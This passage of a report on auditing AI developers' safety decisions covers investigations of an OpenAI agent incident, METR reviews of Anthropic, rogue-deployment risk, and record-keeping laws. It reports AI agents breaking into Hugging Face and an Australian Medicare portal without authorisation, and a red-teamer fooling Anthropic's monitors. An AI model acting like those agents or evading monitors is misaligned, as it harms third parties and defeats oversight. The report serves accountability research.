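An auditor would also have to judge these decisions by what the staff knew then. Before the restart, OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and it reports that the agents then found a flaw nobody had known of. The advice of 27 June may have looked better to whoever was on call than it does now. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

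OpenAI plans to clarify who can pause work after an incident like this one and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that it was unclear in July who could approve a restart, although people may have understood this without writing it down. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Legal privilege may keep some of what it learns from auditors, because its outside lawyers took part in the response and retained experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist them.

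### Whether the terms allowed an independent investigation

Critics argue that OpenAI had too much control. The Indian Express reports that the company dictated the terms, limited the scope to the week of the attack, and admitted the researchers for only a few days, so that their account may not be the full story. Mother Jones raises the short visits and the reliance on AI agents. Writing about OpenAI's later arrangements with outside assessors, it argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what outsiders examine. (Its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

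METR's own recommendations support part of this criticism. In late July it called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model, and how training had produced the behaviour was outside the investigation's scope.

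METR replies that bringing in outsiders early and voluntarily is valuable, and that OpenAI gave the investigators more access when they asked. The record of the three visits shows that the investigation grew from two days to six and from about 80 transcripts to about 1,300. OpenAI also increased tenfold the limit on how fast the investigators could run its models. According to Forlini, METR said the exercise set "an excellent precedent".

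Perhaps the best evidence of OpenAI's good faith is that it produced the 30 per cent figure, which showed how incomplete its own selection had been. It also had a practical reason to supply more data. If it had refused, readers of the published report would have learned that the investigators had seen a minority of the relevant activity. Financial auditors have similar leverage when they report a scope limitation, but they usually also have a legal right to see the books. The METR and Redwood investigators could only ask for data, and OpenAI could have stopped cooperating at any point.

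METR's need for the company's goodwill also influenced the report. Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they knew a serious investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The disclosure is to their credit, but a reader can't tell which passages this concern changed.

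The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the questions than to the answers. OpenAI greatly expanded the data available to the investigators, who tested it and published the weaknesses they found, but the seven questions stayed the same throughout.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the sole external investigation of the incident and list many of the same restrictions. They also ran simulated audits to see how much extra data and computing power can make up for limited access to a model. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating bias, but access was decisive for detecting a developer who had substituted a false answer for the model's real one. These audits tested models rather than searching company records, so the results apply only loosely here. Still, the investigators partly made up for limited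 access with data, since they learned a great deal from the additional transcripts about a model they could not run. More transcripts would not have shown them who approved the restart on 7 July. To find that out, they would have needed OpenAI's tickets, messages and staff interviews, and an eighth question about the approval added to the investigation's seven.

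## External reviews of how AI developers made safety decisions

The METR and Redwood investigators had no mandate to ask who at OpenAI approved what. Other outsiders have come closer to asking this. Reviewers invited by a developer mostly assessed its argument that its models were safe. Litigants and politicians, who had the power to demand answers, asked more about what people did, but most of what they have made public so far is testimony.

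### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on two of its Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was very little risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It described the exercise as practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

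According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked for public comments on the argument and on the passages it planned to redact. It did not ask METR to determine who had approved the release of Opus 4 or whether the approval followed the policy.

Anthropic chose the first set of records. It shared the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below the autonomy threshold for "ASL-4", a stricter level of safeguards. METR was assessing the risk rather than how Anthropic made that decision, and did not report in its review who made it, when, or whether anyone objected.

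METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had answered a similar checklist for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) cited the answers as a reason for more confidence in METR's test results. Answers to these checklists are the company's own statements. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read its answers, which gives anyone who knows that an answer is wrong a chance to object.

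In one of its answers, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the error to miscommunication within the company. An honest attestation can therefore be wrong, and METR would have relied on this one if it had not asked for details.

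METR had a few ways to check what Anthropic told it. It had already measured the length of tasks Claude models could complete, and Anthropic let METR speak to Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

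Reviewers who interview only one employee can easily miss a problem. If a quarter of the relevant employees knew of it and would have mentioned it, reviewers who interviewed one at random would miss it 75 per cent of the time, and those who interviewed ten would miss it about 6 per cent of the time.

METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although the argument partly depended on them. Anthropic also said it had received no internal reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage, and METR describes no independent check of that claim. When it announced the review, METR said it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

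The public can read METR's whole review, which includes the checklist questions but not the answers. Anthropic had the right to check the text for confidential information before publication and made no changes. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions, so readers of the final review see only some of the problems METR first found.

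METR has since made such revisions easier to follow. In February 2026, Anthropic sent it a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed by a revised version in March. METR published a separate review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed (METR, 2026). According to METR (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for this work and showed it five passages missing from the public report.

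METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. This conclusion is fairly well supported, because the models' limited abilities were evidence against sabotage even where METR doubted Anthropic's other arguments. But METR's review is little help to an auditor who wants to know how Anthropic decided to release the models.

### Four companies and a silent exit

For its next large exercise, METR (2025) planned to combine its own tests with information requested from developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines companies rather than single models, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small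 one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR again assessed risk at a particular time, not who had approved the agents' use.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the full chain of thought, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR could test the models' abilities itself, but it relied more on the companies for facts about training and internal use. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records the companies' statement that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable.

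A METR researcher also spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting as an AI trying to escape the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Financial auditors call this kind of direct test reperformance. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately, and METR did nothing similar at the other three companies, so its evidence on monitoring was uneven across the four.

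METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Unlike in the 2025 review, the companies had no right to approve the final text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

However, until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left the exercise without the public learning of it. Nothing suggests that any did, but a reader can't tell whether four companies started or five. A company that expects an embarrassing result has the most reason to leave, so the ones that stay may look better than the industry as a whole. By comparison, listed companies in the United States must announce when their financial auditor resigns or is dismissed.

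The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It says its work depends on good relations with them. These were reasonable compromises for a first attempt with four competitors, but they make the report a poor source for anyone investigating one company's conduct.

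### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned to OpenAI, a committee of its new directors hired WilmerHale to review his dismissal as chief executive. The review concerned a specific decision, but not one about releasing a model.

According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review's main conclusions were that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published no list of the documents, no account of how the firm had selected them, and no interview notes, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions.

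The former directors' evidence makes the missing detail more important. In video testimony played in May 2026, former board member Tasha McCauley said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. This is compatible with the summary, because directors can stop believing what they hear about safety reviews without thinking that any product is dangerous. WilmerHale may have examined Altman's statement to the board about the safety panel's approvals, which Toner had checked against the paperwork, but the summary does not discuss it.

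### Checking whether a company follows its own framework

A compliance review would come closest to answering an auditor's question about approval and release. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that a third party would check about once a year whether the company had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic had run the required tests, written the required report and obtained sign-off before the release, but would not judge whether the company was right to consider the model safe.

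A reviewer needs less technical expertise to check dates and signatures than to assess a model, and findings about them are harder to dispute. But a company could pass the review after making a bad decision if its records of that decision were complete.

No report from such a compliance review appears to be public. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic commissioned one and kept it private or never commissioned one.

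Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports, which set out its case that the risks from its models are acceptable. The new policy provides for outside experts to review these reports in some circumstances. METR (2026) has reviewed one section of the first report, on the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. The main published form of outside review at Anthropic therefore assesses Anthropic's argument about risk. METR can judge whether that argument is sound, but this doesn't show that the person who approved a release had read it, or that it existed when the release was approved.

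Researchers scored other developers' frameworks against recognised risk-management practice. They calculated that a company that adopted all the best practices found in these frameworks would score only 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The scores measure what the companies have written down, not what they do.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

During discovery in an American lawsuit, the parties exchange documents and their lawyers can question witnesses under oath. The jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI saw emails, diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But what the public learned about safety approvals came mainly from people's recollections.

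The most specific testimony came from Murati and Campbell. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati answered "no" when asked whether Altman had told the truth about the supposed legal clearance to skip the safety board. Courthouse News reported that Campbell considered the early launch in India a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety process. Neither account came with a published sign-off, exception or deployment log that outsiders could use to check it.

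Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion rested on those assumptions, and he had no knowledge of the release. Murati's testimony may concern the same episode, but the verdict did not settle what happened.

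Discovery has one clear advantage over an invited review, because opposing lawyers choose the evidence. If Musk's side showed half of an embarrassing exchange, OpenAI's side could show the rest. But lawyers look for what helps them win. This case was about OpenAI's mission and structure, so neither side had much reason to establish the exact hour a model began serving users in India. Companies also usually hand over documents under a confidentiality order, so the public sees only those that a lawyer files openly or uses at trial.

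### When OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI said it found no sign that patient records had been accessed. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the responsible minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* built a timeline from them.

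| Date (2026, Australian Eastern time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
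| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. The two dates are consistent because it was still 18 June in California.

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach before it told the government. The company had a record of the breach by 12 August and may have made it earlier. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

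Kwon's explanation is plausible, but he gave it after the delay had become a scandal. The tabled messages can't confirm it, because they come from the Australian government's files. They are good evidence of when the warning arrived and what officials did with it, but they don't show who at OpenAI knew about the breach in August, who decided to wait, or whether anyone argued for telling Australia sooner. An auditor would start with the internal note of 12 August and then follow the messages between its author and whoever sent the email in September.

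The Australian officials also had reasons to be careful about publicity. One wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to announce anything without mutual agreement, a message that became public only because of the senator's request. Governments also select which documents to release, though in this case the company under scrutiny did not make the selection.

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. Every power to compel evidence has this limit, because a parliament can't demand records of an incident it has never heard of. OpenAI has been using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents and has notified more than 100 organisations. To estimate how many incidents the search misses, outsiders would need an elusion sample, which is a random sample of the records the search did not flag.

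### The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

The July attack on Hugging Face led American politicians to ask about the decisions that the METR and Redwood investigation had left out. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman with 16 questions and a request for documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that one question was why OpenAI had continued its tests after seeing signs of rogue activity.

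Hawley wrote that the evidence showed OpenAI had known about the behaviour and let the tests continue. He cited the METR and Redwood report, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the investigators had not determined when OpenAI learned of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's own report supports his claim better because it describes warnings before the attack, but it does not identify who knew of them when the tests resumed.

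OpenAI first responded publicly that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). No answer to the 16 questions appears to be public. Members of the House of Representatives had earlier asked for internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones.

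Hawley's letter was a request, not a subpoena, and control of the committee is about to change. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the full committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). In that statement, she did not commit to pursuing Hawley's questions.

On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed this with the agency. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. Investigators could use these to compare what a company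 told customers about safety with what its staff were writing at the time. The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

The FTC has published no findings. It generally has to keep what it collects confidential, so the public may see the documents only if the agency brings a case, and then only the ones it relies on. A company could also violate its own safety framework when it approves something without misleading any consumer, and the FTC might then have no reason to pursue it.

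Meanwhile, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states asked it for information about the attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, and those cases could eventually lead to discovery.

### Voluntary and compelled evidence

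Compulsion has been slower than cooperation so far, though the starting points differ from case to case.

| Case | Time before publication | Who chose the evidence | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the pilot report | 69 days from receiving the draft | Anthropic, then METR through its questions | The review, without the checklist answers |
| Frontier Risk Report | 64 days from the end of the period studied | The companies and METR, which also ran its own tests | The joint report, without the private ones |
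| *Musk v. OpenAI* | About 21 months from the federal suit to the May testimony | Lawyers for both sides | Testimony and trial exhibits |
| Medicare breach | 157 days from the breach to the tabled documents | The Australian government | Almost 100 pages of messages |
| FTC inquiry | Nothing yet | The FTC, through its demands | Nothing yet |

Voluntary reviewers have also examined the technology in more depth. METR had far more access to models and their reasoning than the trial or the Sydney hearing gave outsiders. But the companies agreed the scope in advance, and METR asked more about models and safeguards than about the people in charge of them. Compelled witnesses have had to talk about colleagues, lawyers and delays, which a company is unlikely to volunteer for review.

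A legal demand doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In October 2026 senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to New York's city council. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened subpoenas, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was subpoenaed but stayed away, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). The council's speaker complained that the witnesses did not answer directly. Three of the four worked on policy, but an auditor would rather question the person who approved a release and the engineer who objected to it.

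There appears to be no published case of an outsider reconstructing an AI developer's safety decision from primary records, as the NTSB did for the opening of Boeing's door plug. METR saw the evidence behind Anthropic's threshold ruling but did not reconstruct how the company reached it. Murati and Campbell described approvals that OpenAI had allegedly skipped, but no public records confirm their accounts. The Australian messages are primary records, but they begin when OpenAI's email reached the government. Private reconstructions may exist, including at WilmerHale.

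Invited reviews and compulsory demands for records could work better together. An invited reviewer can learn where records are kept and who holds them, which makes a later demand more precise. A credible threat of compulsion also makes cooperation more likely, as Valukas found at Lehman and New York's council found with AI developers.

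## Records AI developers must keep and designs that make them searchable

Outside reviewers can read only what the company recorded and kept. Since September 2025, three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws and the European Union's rules require developers to document how they manage risk, but none of the three state laws requires a record of who approved a release.

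### What the laws require

The state laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model.

California acted first, with SB 53, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer must publish a report by the day it deploys a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. An auditor can learn the company's policy and test results from these documents, but not who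 approved the model or when.

The main provisions of SB 53 set only one retention period. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. This rule doesn't cover the tickets, notes and messages behind the document, so a company could delete them after 90 days without breaking it.

The definition of "deploy" also leaves gaps. It covers making a model available to a third party, so a launch in a single country would count. But it exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and a company might describe a small launch as an evaluation. Restarting an internal test, as OpenAI did on 7 July, is not a deployment. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly.

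The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The report must give the date of the incident, but not the date staff learned of it. To check whether a company met the deadline, an investigator would need an internal record of who knew what and when, and the law does not require one.

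The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a large developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. Skipping a written sign-off is therefore a violation if the framework requires one before each release, but a framework that mentions only a "review" may leave nothing in writing to check. A company can loosen its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

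An earlier version of the New York law required developers to document and keep detailed test results, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists an annual independent audit and a duty to show state officials unredacted safety protocols. The replacement that the governor signed in March 2026 has neither the audit nor the rule on test results. It does give a new state office the power to make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, and that office might be able to add a record-keeping rule without a new law. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would bring back an annual outside check, which would also cover whether the company's redactions are justified.

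Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside party every year from 2028 to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency. One rule requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor can check whether each release had the approval required by the framework. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The audit report must explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

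The Illinois rules have weaknesses too. The developer must keep the full audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but the audit provisions do not require it to keep the records the auditor relied on. The developer can also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

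The EU comes closest to requiring a record of decisions. Its AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models maintain technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers of the riskiest models who sign its safety chapter agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that the AI Office can ask for them. But the code lets them keep this information in different places and compile it only when asked, so an auditor who arrives before such a request may still have to search each place separately.

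| Rules | Records that must exist | Minimum retention | Who can see them | Do they cover decisions? | Is an index required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries | Redacted information: 5 years | The public; summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | No, only policies and results | No |
| New York | As in California | Redacted information: 5 years | The public; summaries go to the Department of Financial Services | No, only policies and results | No |
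| Illinois | As in California, plus an annual audit report | Redacted information: 5 years; audit report: deployment plus 5 years | The auditor, with broad access; the public and the state see redacted reports | The auditor can examine them, but nobody has to record them | No |
| EU Act and code | Technical documentation; key risk decisions for signatories of the safety chapter | Model documentation: 10 years after release, under the code | The AI Office, on request | Yes, under the code | No |

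California has since passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. *California is deciding who may verify AI* gives January 2028 as the state's deadline for certifying them. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. These laws could make it easier to find a competent auditor, but they don't give auditors access to more records.

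### Commitments without a law behind them

Federal audit requirements for frontier developers were still proposals in late November 2026, according to Goyal and colleagues. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so an auditor could not use it to force a company to produce a document.

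Anthropic committed the same month to having embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Like the monitors that prosecutors impose, embedded evaluators can ask for a record before memories fade, and those who attend a release review can also take their own notes at the time. The main risk is that they come to depend on the company for access and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with significant access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

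How much the public learns will depend on what evaluators are allowed to publish. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR and Redwood report, and Mother Jones has objected to the company's control over what later assessors examine. Developers have good reasons to keep unfixed security flaws and unreleased products confidential. A reasonable compromise would let the company remove sensitive facts but not findings. Evaluators could always publish the questions they asked, the kinds of records the company refused to show them, and whether any removal affected their conclusions.

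### What an auditor takes on trust at each assurance level

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ partly in how many of the company's internal records the auditor reads. At level one she gets an organisation chart, written statements from the company and limited information about decisions on the audited system. She takes the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect a gap between its documents and its practice. For example, she might read that the safety committee approves every release but be unable to check whether it approved the one she is auditing.

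Decision records become a regular part of the audit at level two. The auditor reads release checklists, logs of concerns that staff raised with managers, and records of past decisions. She also interviews staff in several departments. For example, auditors at this level might report that they "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Level two is the lowest level that could answer the question about approval and release. The auditor must still assume that the records she samples are typical of the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

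At level three, the auditor has continuous access to internal communications about safety and security, and reviews major decisions, including exceptions to safety rules, as people make them. She no longer has to reconstruct most decisions afterwards, but still has to trust that the monitoring works. At level four, several independent teams inspect the company at short notice, and the computing infrastructure keeps logs that reveal tampering. Brundage and colleagues expect this level to catch a company that deliberately shows auditors only some of its records.

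They also want auditors to have meeting notes and decision logs where the audit calls for them, and at the highest levels they suggest several ways to detect selective disclosure. Auditors could draw random samples from logs, compare public documents with private ones, and check how the company used its computing power, which might reveal an undisclosed model. Employees could report missing records through protected channels and perhaps earn a reward. The sampling and comparison don't require level-four technology, so an auditor could use both now if the company let her choose the sample.

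They want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This goes further than the international and American standards they cite, which normally call for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. A contract could set a stricter rule for unjustified refusals, but the auditor and the company would have to agree on it beforehand.

### An index made before outsiders arrive

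An external auditor may spend her first week finding out where the records are. A company's internal auditors could locate them in advance. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check the company's controls and report to its board. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up internal audit teams, and they describe three kinds of review, which cover the models, the systems around them, and the company's governance.

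Governance reviews cover release approvals, warnings to senior managers and decisions to override a control. Gomez and colleagues rate these reviews as the cheapest of the three, the least disruptive to releases and the slowest to go out of date. These ratings are judgements, not measurements from a working team. But governance reviews need little specialist equipment, so a developer could probably start with them.

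The EU code requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how the company manages systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code leaves open whether employees or outsiders do the assessment. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access.

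Before an external audit, the internal team could prepare:

- a list of every store that might hold safety records, with its custodian, its deletion period and the people who can open it;
- a table matching each model's code names, version numbers and product names;
- a list of every model version that staff or customers have used, from the deployment logs;
- the dates and invitees of every release review, including cancelled ones;
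- a list of the chat channels and shared folders in which each safety team works.

This index would describe the records without copying them, and an auditor could use it to run something close to a catalogue-level search. With the table of names, she would not have to guess that "Heron" and "version 4.2" were the same model. She could test the index by picking versions from customer bills and checking whether each one appears.

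Internal auditors work for the company they check, and a manager might ask them to leave an awkward channel off the index. An external auditor should therefore use the index to find records but not assume it is complete. If she finds a store of records that it omits, she should ask why.

### One entry in a decision register

A decision register is a single running list of decisions, each with an identifier and links to its evidence. It complements the index, which lists where records are stored but not the decisions themselves. In the earlier invented example, the auditor could not establish the approval of release 11. If the company had kept a register, the entry for that release might have looked like this.

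| Field | Entry for release 11 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | D-0011 |
| Decision | Release to all customers; made at the review on 4 March |
| Framework | Version 3, in force since 10 January |
| Model version | 4.2, build 7; also called "Heron"; digital fingerprint attached |
| Test runs | 118 (biology), 119 (cyberattacks, crashed), 120 (cyberattacks, repeated) |
| Threshold finding | Below the high-risk threshold in both areas, but close to it for cyberattacks |
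| Dissent | An evaluation engineer thinks run 120 gave the model too little time. Reply: the time limit follows the framework. She still disagrees |
| Approver | Head of safety, 4 March, 14:50 |
| Exception | An outside test is unfinished. The chief executive allows release without it until 18 March |
| Links | Risk assessment as it stood on 4 March, meeting notes, chat thread, deployment ticket; legal advice of 3 March held separately |

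The auditor could check most of this against the underlying records in a day. She would open run 120, check that the head of safety had the authority to approve the release, and find out whether the outside test was finished by 18 March. If it wasn't, she would ask who extended the exception. She could also interview the engineer who disagreed, whose name is in the entry.

Some details in the entry are easy to leave out but very useful. The entry lists the crashed test because a company could otherwise run a test several times and record only the most reassuring result. It links to the risk assessment as it stood on 4 March, not to the latest version. It also records the time of the approval separately from the time of the meeting, so the auditor can compare the approval time with the deployment log.

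A register should include releases as well as decisions to continue or restart work after an alert, to use a new model internally, and to waive a safety rule. At OpenAI, neither the decision to let testing continue on 27 June nor the restart on 7 July released a model to customers, so a register of releases alone would miss both. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a company's best-known product and miss riskier models elsewhere, such as preview versions for partners or versions adapted for one customer, so the register should include those models too.

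### A log that exposes later changes

Someone with access to the register might later delete the engineer's objection. A hash-chained log would expose the deletion. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. A file always produces the same fingerprint unless it is changed, and changing even one letter produces a completely different one. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

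The log works as follows.

1. The company writes the first entry, *e*₁, and computes its fingerprint, *h*₁.
2. When it writes the second entry, it joins *h*₁ to the new text and computes the fingerprint of both together, *h*₂. It repeats this for every later entry, so *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text.
3. Every Friday the company sends the latest fingerprint to someone it does not control, such as the auditor. She can't read the entries from it.
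4. During the audit, she receives the entries themselves, computes all the fingerprints again from the beginning, and compares the result with the one she received on that Friday.

A small example shows how changing one entry alters the later fingerprints. Suppose each entry is a number and, starting from 0, the company computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 5, adding the entry, and keeping the remainder after division by 97. The entries 12, 7 and 25 give the fingerprints 12, 67 and 69, and the auditor keeps the 69. If someone later changes the second entry from 7 to 8, the fingerprints become 12, 68 and 74. When the auditor recomputes them, she gets 74 instead of 69 and knows that something has changed.

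This toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the third entry from 25 to 20 would bring the final fingerprint back to 69. Nobody knows how to find a replacement entry that does this with SHA-256.

Without the Friday message, the company could change an entry, recompute every later fingerprint and show the auditor a chain with no visible fault. Even with it, the company can rewrite the current week's entries before Friday, so more frequent messages give better protection. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed this way of linking records in 1991 and later founded a company that published a weekly fingerprint in *The New York Times*.

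The company can still correct mistakes. If the approver's name is wrong, for example, it adds a new entry with the correct name, the date and the reason, and leaves the original unchanged.

An unbroken chain doesn't prove that the company recorded everything. If the head of safety approved release 11 aloud and nobody made an entry, every fingerprint will still match. The fingerprints will also match if an entry was false when it was made, such as one that says "no dissent" when three people objected. A company could also keep two chains and show different ones to different auditors, who could detect this by comparing fingerprints.

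The auditor has to trace releases back to the register. A company can make this easier by having its deployment system add an entry to the register automatically whenever a model version goes live. A release without approval would then appear as a deployment with no matching decision. This does not cover models running outside the deployment system, which is one reason to check how the company uses its computing power.

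Brundage and colleagues place tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure at level four, which they consider infeasible for now. But a developer could start a chain now for the decision register alone, because a few hundred short entries a year need very little computing power.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The last column of this table rates the evidence from government, companies and document searches. Only the tracing tests at OpenAI come from an AI developer.

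| Obstacle | Government or corporate remedy | Counterpart at an AI developer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
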